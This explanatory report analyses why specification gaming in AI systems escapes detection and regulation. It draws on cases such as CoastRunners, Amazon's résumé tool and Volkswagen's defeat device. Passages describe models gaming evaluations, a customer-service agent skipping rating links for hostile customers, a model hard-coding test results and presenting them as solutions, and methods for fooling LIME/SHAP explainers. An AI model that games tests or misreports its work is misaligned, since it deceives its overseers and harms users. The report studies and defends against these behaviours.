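# Why specification gaming goes unnoticed and unregulated when systems are opaque and the harm is hidden

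## What specification gaming is and how it comes to light

Specification gaming happens when an AI system scores well on the objective its designers gave it but defeats the purpose of that objective. Many of the best-known examples come from games and simulations, but the problem is more serious when AI systems rank job applicants, choose what people read or answer their questions. The owner of such a system usually watches the score, so a system that games its specification appears to be doing well.

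A machine-learning system acquires its behaviour through training rather than having it programmed line by line. A developer chooses a statistical model, supplies data or a simulated environment, and writes an objective function, a mathematical expression that turns performance into a number. Training then gradually adjusts the model's parameters to improve that number. Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that this method typically forces designers to specify a simplified stand-in, usually called a proxy, for what they really want. Counting misclassified pictures is a good enough proxy for image recognition, and predicting the next word of a text has turned out to be a powerful, if imperfect, proxy for answering sensibly. Reliable proxies are harder to find for more complex tasks.

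### The boat and the three levels

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning experiment with the game. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") acts, receives rewards and learns to repeat whatever earned them. Most players take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player did in the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

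Training produced a boat that scored points without finishing the race. It turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets and timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Rudner and Toner use three levels to describe what went wrong. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, a boat that wins races. The design specification is the objective the designer writes down, the game's own score. The revealed specification is what the system actually does, which was to circle the lagoon. (The scheme is older than their brief. Analytics India Magazine reported on DeepMind researchers who used it.) The boat followed its design specification exactly. The mistake was using the score as a substitute for winning the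 race, and it came to light only through the boat's behaviour.

Some of these levels are easier to inspect than others. An ideal specification exists mostly in people's heads. The design specification is in the developer's files, which outsiders seldom see. The revealed specification appears only in the system's behaviour, sometimes only across very many cases. To recognise gaming, an observer has to compare the behaviour with the intention, which requires some access to both.

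### A narrow sense and a broad one

In a 2020 DeepMind post, *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In this narrow sense of the term, a system exploits a loophole that its designers would have closed had they thought of it.

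In the broad sense, specification gaming includes cases where the designers choose a poor proxy and the system optimises it faithfully, without exploiting any loophole. Amazon built a tool that rated résumés from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before. The company wanted strong candidates but had, in effect, asked for candidates who resembled past hires, so the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Another example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, which predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Rudner and Toner also include the feeds of Facebook and YouTube, which they describe as optimising for engagement (time on the site, clicks) and which appear to have served some users extremist material because it kept them there.

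Rudner and Toner call these cases misspecification and reserve "specification gaming" for the loopholes. Using the term for both risks stretching it too far, because almost any disappointing product optimises something its buyers did not want. Feeds are a difficult case. Rudner and Toner suppose that a platform's ideal specification would "presumably" be engagement without radicalisation. But if the company wanted only watch time, it got what it wanted, and the harm came from indifference, which they treat as a separate matter. Still, in both misspecification and loopholes, a measurable stand-in diverges from its purpose, and a rejected applicant cannot tell which of the two kept her from getting an interview. This report therefore uses the term for both.

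Even the narrow sense has no clear boundary. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol surprised expert Go players and helped the program win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. Someone has to say what the task was for. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) make this part of their working definition. An action games the specification if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. Including users allows someone other than the developer to say what the system was supposed to do.

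### Bugs, frauds and people who game the measure

An ordinary bug is a fault in the program, and repairing it restores the intended behaviour. The boat's program had no such fault. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification of the task, and they note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unwanted solution that a poorer one would have missed. Better engineering can therefore make gaming worse. Sometimes gaming does involve a bug. One simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A bug in the simulator's physics made this possible, and the robot learned through training to score by exploiting it.

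Fraud by the maker is also different from specification gaming, because someone knows about it. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and changed the engine's settings while the test ran. The Environmental Law Institute's *When Cars Lie* describes this as fairly simple rule-based programming. People wrote the rule deliberately, and an investigator could in principle find the code and the employees responsible for it. Even so, the deception went undetected for years and spread to hundreds of thousands of vehicles. A learned system can develop similar behavior with no such code or employee for an investigator to find.

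People also game measures that others use to judge them. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which feeds into officers' promotion and pay. Officers misreported crimes or left them out. Clarke reports that in one year, reported crime in New York fell by 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40 percent. He took these figures from a podcast, so they deserve some caution. The case illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

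The law is about people, but the same reasoning applies to learning systems. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, models a proxy and a goal as two directions with an angle between them, and uses the cosine of that angle to measure how much information the proxy contains about the goal. At 0 degrees, all effort put into the proxy also serves the goal. At 90 degrees, the cosine is zero and effort put purely into the proxy neither helps nor harms the goal. Beyond 90 degrees, it harms the goal. Braganza models competing people, but he compares the proxy to a learning system's objective function, and in his model the circling boat would be at about 90 degrees. He also remarks that the misdirected effort stays hidden as long as the proxy remains the main measure of performance. This applies to both police departments and recommendation feeds.

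### Why the laboratory cases surface quickly

The boat's failure was easy to notice because its makers were watching, and they could see it on fire in a lagoon instead of winning the race. They also had nothing to gain by keeping quiet, since no customer had bought the system and the failure illustrated a useful point about reward design. According to Rudner and Toner, the simplest specification problems usually become obvious well before deployment. The problems that should worry policymakers are subtle and slow, and may appear only over long periods or at large scale.

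Even in a laboratory, specification gaming is hard to notice when people cannot see clearly what a system is doing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that human evaluators rewarded based on what they saw through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping the object.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recently made the same point with language models. They built eight settings, each with a known opportunity to score well by unintended means, and tested frontier models in them, mostly 2025 releases such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Telling a model not to exploit the weakness, or letting it abandon the task, substantially reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it.

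Gaming was easier to detect in the sales setting than in the customer-service setting. A model short of its sales quota could log an invalid sale, and anyone who checked the log against the emails would see it. In the customer-service setting, the model had to end each conversation by sending the customer a link for rating its performance. Some simulated customers were friendly and others belligerent, and a model gaming its ratings would leave out the link more often for the belligerent ones. The researchers measured gaming as the share of belligerent customers who got no link minus the share of friendly customers who got none, counting negative results as zero. In any single conversation, a missing link looks like an oversight, and a company running such an agent on real customers would see excellent ratings. The pattern appears only when the two groups are compared, which the researchers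 could do because they had written both kinds of customer themselves.

### Three routes to discovery

Once a system is in use, gaming can come to light when the developer or an outsider finds it, or when an affected person complains. An affected person is anyone whose interests the system's output helps or harms, whether or not they use the system or have heard of it.

The developer is best placed to notice specification gaming. Amazon's own engineers discovered what the résumé tool was doing, though it took them several months even with access to the training data. The deployer, the organisation that uses a system on or for other people, may also be well placed, as a hospital is when its doctors correct notes drafted by an AI scribe. Both have a commercial interest in the system, which may or may not give them a reason to look for gaming.

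Outsiders have less access, but they have still found many problems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how the 2018 Gender Shades study, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found severe accuracy gaps in commercial face-analysis systems. The paper also describes Twitter's automatic photo cropping, which used a model of visual salience to choose which part of a picture to show. In 2020 users noticed that the crop often favoured white faces over Black ones and began public experiments. Twitter then published the algorithm and offered prizes to anyone who found biases in it. Both are cases of bias, and only the cropping tool clearly involved a poor proxy, but outsiders would have to find specification gaming in much the same way. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 151 independent audits in which roughly 8 to 10 percent of algorithmic recommendations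 were potentially harmful. Auditors tend to look where they already suspect trouble, so the figure may not apply to algorithms in general, but it suggests that audits are worth doing.

User complaints can expose a fault quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to post examples of the new version flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, treat the episode as evidence that ordinary users notice things that developers miss. They also treat it as a warning, because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts, some from people who were provoking the model on purpose. A fault that affects a small group, in a way nobody would post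 about, would not reach the company this way. Dai and colleagues propose standing systems in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI product and an administrator looks for patterns, as American health agencies do for vaccines. To their knowledge, no such system for AI is in mainstream use.

Dai and colleagues list several public databases of AI incidents, so the claim in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that no system yet tracks AI harms at all is slightly too strong. But those databases mostly gather news stories, which leave out harms that nobody noticed, so reported cases are still only a minimum count, as the paper argues. Audits that draw on users' reports have a related weakness. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) observes that existing methods focus on harms people can report feeling, and can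 miss those that arise from how someone uses a personalised tool.

### From discovery to a remedy

Discovering specification gaming does not by itself oblige anyone to act. A court or regulator must establish several further facts before ordering a remedy. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes an audit process that starts by identifying that there is an AI system to examine, which is not always clear, and what harm it might do. Only then can auditors gather evidence, either by querying the system through access its owner provides or, failing that, by collecting data on its behaviour from outside. Finally, they take their results to an audience that can force a change.

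Statutes differ, but the authority will usually also need to show that some person or group is worse off than they would have been under a different system or decision (the counterfactual), that the system caused this, and that an identifiable organisation broke a duty by building or using the system. Some rules also require proof of intent or of an agreement. An order to stop is of little use unless someone can say what must change.

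To bring a claim, a woman whom the résumé tool had marked down would have to learn that software had rated her, show that a fair rating would have been higher, and show that the difference came from the wording of her résumé rather than her experience. Rudner and Toner note that it is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice, so she might never learn that it had rated her.

Sometimes a suspicion leads to an audit and then to a remedy. After concerns arose about the fairness of an algorithm at DUO, the Dutch agency that handles student grants, outside auditors examined it using data and documentation that the agency willingly supplied. A compensation plan of 61 million euros followed, with refunds for more than 10,000 students.

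### The argument

Specification gaming is difficult to detect when every way of discovering it fails at once. In 2020, Clarke gave part of the reasoning. He argued that the police officers who manipulated CompStat were liable to be caught because human institutions are at least partly readable, whereas machine-learning systems are hard to interpret and may interfere with a measurement unobserved. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that such systems are much easier to inspect than humans, so replacing people with them need not make cheating harder to catch. He allowed that a single system that replaced an entire institution would probably be less readable than the institution, and Clarke conceded that the replacement of individuals was the nearer prospect.

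Clarke's point concerns only the reading of systems. The fuller argument adds the motives of those who might look, the position of those who suffer the harm, and the design of the law:

1. Few people have a reason to look for specification gaming in a system that is scoring well.
2. Those who do look cannot read a learned system well enough to tell why it produces its outputs.
3. The people whom the system harms often cannot raise the alarm, because they do not recognise their loss as a loss or do not connect it with the system.
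4. Most rules that could put a stop to the gaming rely on someone looking, on someone being able to read the system, or on an affected person complaining.

Therefore, when a system is opaque and its harm is hidden, specification gaming can continue for years after deployment, and most rules will not cover it.

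## Why a learned system can cheat without anyone knowing

A system is opaque when an observer cannot tell why it produces its outputs. *How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise and the way machine-learning models work. A company or government may hide how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming its rules. If the code is available, most of the people it affects may lack the expertise to read it. A learned model can also work in ways that even an expert with full access to it cannot understand.

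A conventional program for sorting résumés might contain a line that subtracts a point for a missing degree, and a programmer can find that line and ask who wrote it. A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, has no such lines. Its parameters are numbers, often billions of them. The network multiplies its inputs by these numbers, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats this over many layers. A single parameter usually contributes to many different outputs. An expert can look up every parameter and still not know why the network rated one applicant above another, although interpretability researchers are trying to work out such reasons from a model's internal computations.

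These sources of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and hiring specialists makes up for a lack of expertise, but neither is enough to explain what a neural network has learned.

An observer may not know a system's objective, its training data or its learned behaviour, and it also matters which of these is unknown. Amazon's engineers knew the objective and training data of their résumé tool, but for months they did not know what behaviour it had learned. When a developer publishes a model's parameters but not its training data, outsiders can study the model's behaviour but not where it came from. Secrecy can hide all three from outsiders, while the complexity of a learned model mainly hides its behaviour, including from the developer.

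### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel software is a useful comparison because only secrecy and a lack of expertise made it opaque. When the company pleaded guilty, it agreed a statement of facts with the Justice Department. According to that statement, supervisors realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both attract American buyers and meet the nitrogen oxide limits due to take effect in 2007. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces these pollutants but produces more soot, which clogs the car's particulate filter.

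Regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place. The standard American test lasts about 31 minutes and follows a published speed profile. Regulators used the test as a proxy for clean driving, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise when a car was being tested.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how the software did this by taking apart the code of the engine control unit, the computer that reads the engine's sensors and sets fuel injection and exhaust treatment. When the engine started, the software checked the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the atmospheric pressure. If these lay within wide limits, which ordinary driving also satisfied, it set a variable to 1, meaning "test". It then tracked how far the car had travelled, *d*, against the time since it had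 first exceeded a certain speed, *t*. Versions from 2007 onwards compared the two with stored pairs of curves, eventually seven of them, several of which closely matched official test cycles. For each pair, the software checked whether

*d*_lower(*t*) ≤ *d* ≤ *d*_upper(*t*).

Once the car had gone outside every pair of curves at least once, it could not be undergoing any known test, and the software set the variable to 0. Other parts of the software used the variable to choose their settings. At 0, they could change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas returned to the engine. In the larger 3.0-litre engines, Audi's engineers reduced the dose of AdBlue, a urea solution that breaks down nitrogen oxides. This allowed a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more room in the boot.

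The software treated every drive as a test until it could rule one out. This lowered the risk that regulators would detect the cheating, but in 2012 Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some exhaust systems were failing because the cars stayed in test mode for too long on the road. They changed the software so that cars started in "street mode" and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed this change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

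### How the road tests exposed it

The discovery began with a small research contract from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that wanted to know how European diesel cars sold in the United States performed on the road. It turned to engineers at West Virginia University, who proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) date the first contact to November 2012, and later slides from the university (2019) include the line "Serendipity played a major role". The United States had no on-road emissions standard for such cars, as one of the engineers explained in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017).

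Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on Californian motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third exceeded the limit only on the mountain route. The two dirtier cars passed the official test on a dynamometer in California, emitting about half the limit or less. The report did not name the manufacturers, but the university later identified both cars as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

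Thompson and colleagues had found a discrepancy but had not identified a defeat device. They suggested a chemical explanation for some of one car's excess emissions and warned against generalising from three vehicles. California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for the cause. Volkswagen supervisors concealed it while appearing to cooperate, and offered a series of supposed fixes. The EPA formally accused the company on 18 September 2015, more than nine years after work on the device began. By then Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 cars with the device in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

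The code could have been read all along. Bosch, which supplied the control unit, had written and documented it, calling the test-detection logic a "customer-specific acoustic condition". Copies of such documents circulated among enthusiasts who modify their cars' engines. But a modern premium car can contain 100 million lines of code, and regulators were measuring exhaust rather than reading software.

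After the scandal broke, Contag and colleagues built a program to search for the device by finding places where the software compared the same measurement with an upper and a lower curve. It flagged 406 of 926 versions of the engine software, spanning eight years. The flagged code could affect exhaust recirculation in at least 268 of them, and the researchers confirmed that it changed the settings in 247 of those.

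The researchers could write this program because they already knew what they were looking for. They found a much simpler mechanism by hand in the Fiat 500X. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the software cleaned the car's nitrogen oxide trap less often. Their program was not designed to find timers of this kind. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test, and had not acknowledged the device when the researchers published. Readable code made it much easier to confirm a suspicion, but in Volkswagen's case the suspicion came from driving the cars.

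### The same trick without a cheat

In his 2021 essay *When AIs Start Hacking*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier imagines a carmaker that asks an AI to design engine software that maximises performance and still passes the emissions test. He suggests that the AI might come up with the same cheat as Volkswagen by itself. The programmers would be satisfied, and nobody would realise what it had done. In a later talk, reported in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), he added that the company might celebrate the new design without knowing it was a fraud.

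Ordinary training could produce this result. Suppose the carmaker trains a neural network to control the engine and rewards it as follows:

reward = performance on the road + performance in the test − λ × (nitrogen oxides above the limit in the test)

Here λ is a large number that heavily penalises failing the test. The formula has no term for nitrogen oxides on the road. Running cleanly there would reduce performance without improving the score, so training favours dirty settings wherever the sensor readings differ from those in a test. The steering angle alone would usually be enough to tell the road from a test. If the readings were always identical, the network would have to run cleanly everywhere. Nobody has to mention cheating or tell the network to recognise tests. The network optimises a badly chosen proxy, and the carmaker sees an excellent score.

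According to Schneier, an AI can search for such solutions only where people have put the rules, the goal and the feedback into a form a computer can use. He expected the ambiguity of most real situations to offer some protection in the near term. Engine control is relatively easy to put into such a form because engineers can simulate engines and measure exhaust.

Much of the evidence against Volkswagen would not exist in Schneier's version, because no line of code would recognise the test. Volkswagen's software recorded whether it had detected a test in one named variable, which is why researchers could trace the effects. A neural network could spread the same dependence on test conditions over thousands of parameters. It might not even have two distinct modes, because emissions could rise gradually as conditions moved away from those of the test.

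No engineer would know about the trick either, so nobody could object to it or describe it to an investigator afterwards. At Volkswagen, by contrast, engineers objected to the device in 2006, and some employees raised concerns again over the steering-wheel check.

Schneier's carmaker would also have no incriminating documents, because nobody there would have intended to deceive. Its files would contain training runs and a passed test. At Volkswagen, by contrast, an engineer warned colleagues by email in May 2006 that the function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning that it served only to defeat the test. That November a supervisor approved the device and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that illustrated how it worked.

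Still, Schneier goes too far in saying that no one would realise. The West Virginia engineers did not read Volkswagen's code, and their instruments would have measured the same excess emissions from a car with a learned controller. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* has since set out a seven-step method for finding suspicious emissions settings by testing vehicles instead of analysing their software. But if regulators asked Schneier's carmaker to explain the excess, it would have no explanation to give, whereas Volkswagen had one and hid it.

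### Whether it would be fraud

The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* records that Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, importing goods by means of false statements, and conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. Volkswagen had admitted that its employees knew the cars failed to meet the standards and agreed to deceive regulators and customers. Schneier's carmaker would also have made false statements, but without knowing they were false. Volkswagen's applications for approval included a declaration about the safety of its emissions systems "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", which a carmaker unaware of the cheating could have signed honestly.

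The learned trick is therefore probably not a fraud at first, although Schneier calls it one. It could become one later if the company received the road-test results and kept telling buyers that its cars were clean, which would put it in much the same position as Volkswagen in 2014. A company that suspected the truth and avoided measuring it would be a harder case, but courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

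The ban on defeat devices would fit Schneier's carmaker much better than a charge of fraud, because American rules define a defeat device by its effect and don't require an intention to deceive. A device is banned if it makes emissions control less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use, and no listed exception applies. Contag and colleagues give the example of Cadillacs from the early 1990s whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which it never was during a test. General Motors had made the change to stop the engines stalling, but it still faced an $11 million fine and a recall. A lawyer might still argue about whether a learned controller has "the purpose" of altering emissions control, a phrase in the wider definition of such devices.

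The exceptions would cause more difficulty. A manufacturer may reduce emissions control when necessary to protect the vehicle from damage. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Average emissions were more than six times the standard. Many manufacturers claimed that their devices were exempt rather than hiding them. To judge such a claim, a regulator has to know why the software reduces emissions control. Written software at least contains the conditions that trigger the reduction, whereas the regulator would have to infer a learned controller's conditions from its behaviour.

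An investigator of Schneier's carmaker would still have plenty of evidence. The reward formula would show that emissions on the road had not counted, the training data would show which driving conditions the network had trained on, and the company's records would show whether it had ever measured emissions outside the laboratory. The investigator could also replay a recorded test through the controller and change only the steering angle. If the engine settings became dirtier, the steering angle was at least part of the cause. None of this would prove that anyone had meant to cheat, but it could show that the company had been careless.

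### Is opacity a choice?

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that opacity comes from the choices of those who build and run a system and from their power over everyone else, not from the technology. Someone always decides that a system is fit for its purpose, and outsiders can demand the reasons. They can study the design record, including the goals, rejected alternatives and tests, or measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll does not accept complexity as an excuse, since aircraft contain very complex systems whose makers still give strong guarantees of safety. He admits that learned models are hard to understand mechanically, but says an organisation that applies one to people without establishing what it does has chosen ignorance, which he calls malpractice.

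The real Volkswagen case largely supports him. The engineers understood the device, but outsiders did not, because Volkswagen could withhold the information and regulators had chosen to rely on a predictable test. Outside measurements costing about $69,000 exposed the problem. The design record was less helpful, at least until prosecutors became involved, because the people who kept it had something to hide. Volkswagen's employees described the emissions system to regulators in detail but left out the device.

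Kroll is also right that the carmaker would be responsible in Schneier's version. It chose a reward that ignored emissions on the road, gave the controller access to the steering angle and accepted a laboratory test as proof that the design worked. It could have made each of these decisions differently, and it could have added a fixed rule outside the network that kept the emissions controls running whenever the engine did not need protection.

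His argument is weaker on whether anyone would understand the system. He holds that when a system's controllers judge it adequate, they have also provided an understanding of its outcomes. The carmaker would judge its design adequate because it had passed the test, and would be wrong. Taking power away from the company would not produce an explanation of what the network was doing, because the company would not have one either. A regulator who seized every file would have the objective, the data and the parameters, but would still have to experiment to find out. This kind of opacity may well begin with a choice, but once the cars are on the road it is a technical property of the system.

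Measurement would still be possible, as Kroll insists, but someone would have to test the car outside the laboratory. A carmaker whose design had just passed the laboratory test would have little reason to do that.

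## What testing and inspection can reveal

People can check a learned system through black-box testing, which means giving it inputs and examining only its outputs, or through inspection, which means working out from its internal computations why it produces those outputs. Black-box testing requires little from the developer except access. How much it can reveal depends partly on how many inputs are tested.

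### How many tests are enough

Suppose a fault appears in a share *r* of cases. The chance that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

A tester needs about 300 random tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 of 100 cases, and about 30,000 for one that occurs in 1 of 10,000. After 30,000 random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000, but a system that handles a million cases a day could still fail in almost 100 of them.

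This assumes that the graders recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only a share *s*, the number of tests needed rises to about 3 / (*rs*), so graders who catch a tenth of the failures need about 300,000 tests to find the 1-in-10,000 fault. Specification gaming tends to make *s* small, because training has selected outputs that score well. For example, a three-star résumé rating looks normal even if the applicant deserved four.

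A tester can find some faults, like the customer-service agent's missing rating links, only by comparing groups, which takes more cases. For an 80 percent chance of telling a 10 percent omission rate from a 5 percent one, at the usual level of statistical significance, the tester needs about 430 conversations from each group.

More tests don't help if the fault appears only with people or conditions missing from the test set, because the rate *r* in the formula is the rate among the tests, which is then zero. Volkswagen's cars, for example, would have passed any number of laboratory tests. Testers need far fewer cases when they know where to look. If a group makes up 1 percent of users and a fault affects 1 in 100 of its members, the fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 cases overall. Random testing needs 30,000 cases to find it, while a tester who already suspects that group needs 300 of its members.

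Test cases can also differ from real use in ways nobody intended. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied Petri, an AI agent that audits other models by staging conversations with them. They scored how hard it was to tell Petri's transcripts from real ones. In audits for reward hacking, a common name for gaming during training or testing, the average score rose from 4.6 percent to 32.8 percent when they gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The models did not cheat at a significantly different rate, so the artificial look of the earlier tests had probably not distorted that result. Testers would have to check whether the same is true of other faults.

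### Explanations after the fact

Many systems that make decisions about people are scoring models with hundreds of variables, and several tools are meant to explain their outputs. LIME takes one decision, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP gives each variable a share of the credit for an output, based on how much the output changes when that variable is added to various combinations of the others. People can use either tool without understanding the model's parameters.

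*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, showed that a dishonest maker can get these tools to give an innocent explanation for a biased model. The tools test the model on altered copies of a case, which often look unlike any real case. The maker can therefore add a program that recognises the copies and applies a harmless rule to them, while the biased model decides real cases. The researchers tried this on several datasets, including COMPAS, which concerns American criminal defendants. The decisions on real cases stayed biased, but the explanations looked innocuous. Volkswagen cheated emissions tests in a similar way, with software that detected the test and changed how the car ran. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, when *SHLIME* proposed one. But the attack requires intent to deceive, so it is little evidence of how often such explanations mislead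 by accident.

An honest explanation still leaves things out. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse a case in which a company lets a hiring manager choose a scoring model, but can see only a simple summary of it, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. The manager wants accurate predictions, while the company also wants to avoid discriminating. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the company can do no better through the summary than to obtain the model

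*f*(*x*) = *x*_S · *β*_company + *r*_manager(*x*).

Here *x*_S stands for the variables in the summary, *β*_company for the weights the company wants them to have, and *r*_manager for how the manager wants to treat everything the summary omits. The manager therefore controls whatever the company can't see, while the company controls only the variables in the summary. Suppose the scores depend on whether applicants have a college degree and whether their résumés have gaps. If the summary covers only the degree, the company can decide how much a degree counts, but the model can still penalise gaps. If women have more gaps, the scores can still put them at a disadvantage.

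The company could insist on a model simple enough to read in full, but such models usually predict less well. In an earlier version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues call this the complexity–oversight trade-off. They later measured it with American credit records, using a lending model that used more than 500 variables and was trained on over 200,000 borrowers. An unregulated lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Requiring a simple model reduced that gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. Allowing the complex model but limiting a summary of its average behaviour left a gap of 0.9 points. When the regulator chose the summary's variables because they were related to differences between the groups, the gap almost disappeared and the predictions remained good.

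So a readable model isn't necessarily fairer, and a partial explanation can be very useful. But the best result depended on the regulator knowing which disparity to look for. A regulator who doesn't suspect a particular kind of gaming has to rely on the general-purpose summary, which may omit the variables that matter.

The regulator also cannot judge the lender by its results alone. Defaults might rise because the lender took hidden risks or because a recession began. According to Blattner and colleagues, a lender that expects punishment in either case may protect itself by rejecting every risky applicant, including many who would have repaid.

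### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then had four teams of auditors investigate the model. The auditors knew there was something to find but not what it was. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the exercise. The secret objective was a kind of specification gaming, since the model aimed to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and the auditors had to identify the single motive behind them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded.

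Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had AI agents play it repeatedly. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13 percent of the time, and often lost because it became stuck on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Winning required both the interpretability tools and the training data search, and few outside auditors would have either.

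Searching the training data may not work so well on a real fault, which might come from a handful of examples or from no particular data at all. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on it. As a language model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the state of the computation. Anthropic trained one copy of the model to turn an activation into a few sentences of English and another to reconstruct the activation from those sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the error that training reduces as

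‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction. Their autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

An AI auditor with this tool found the planted motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is among the strongest interpretability results of 2026, and it matters because the auditor found the motive by examining the model itself instead of tracing it to the training data. Still, at least 85 percent of attempts failed, even though there was certainly a motive to find.

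### What 56 planted faults showed

Because a single planted objective is weak evidence of which methods work in general, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 language models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

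With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. The interpretability tools did worse than the best black-box tools, although some helped with models that were relatively easy to audit. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone. One reason was false leads. For example, a tool that pushed models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

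One planted behaviour closely resembled specification gaming in everyday programming. When given impossible coding problems, the model wrote in the expected test results and presented this as a complete solution. An interpretability tool picked up features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent still had to think of the right hypothesis, and it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead.

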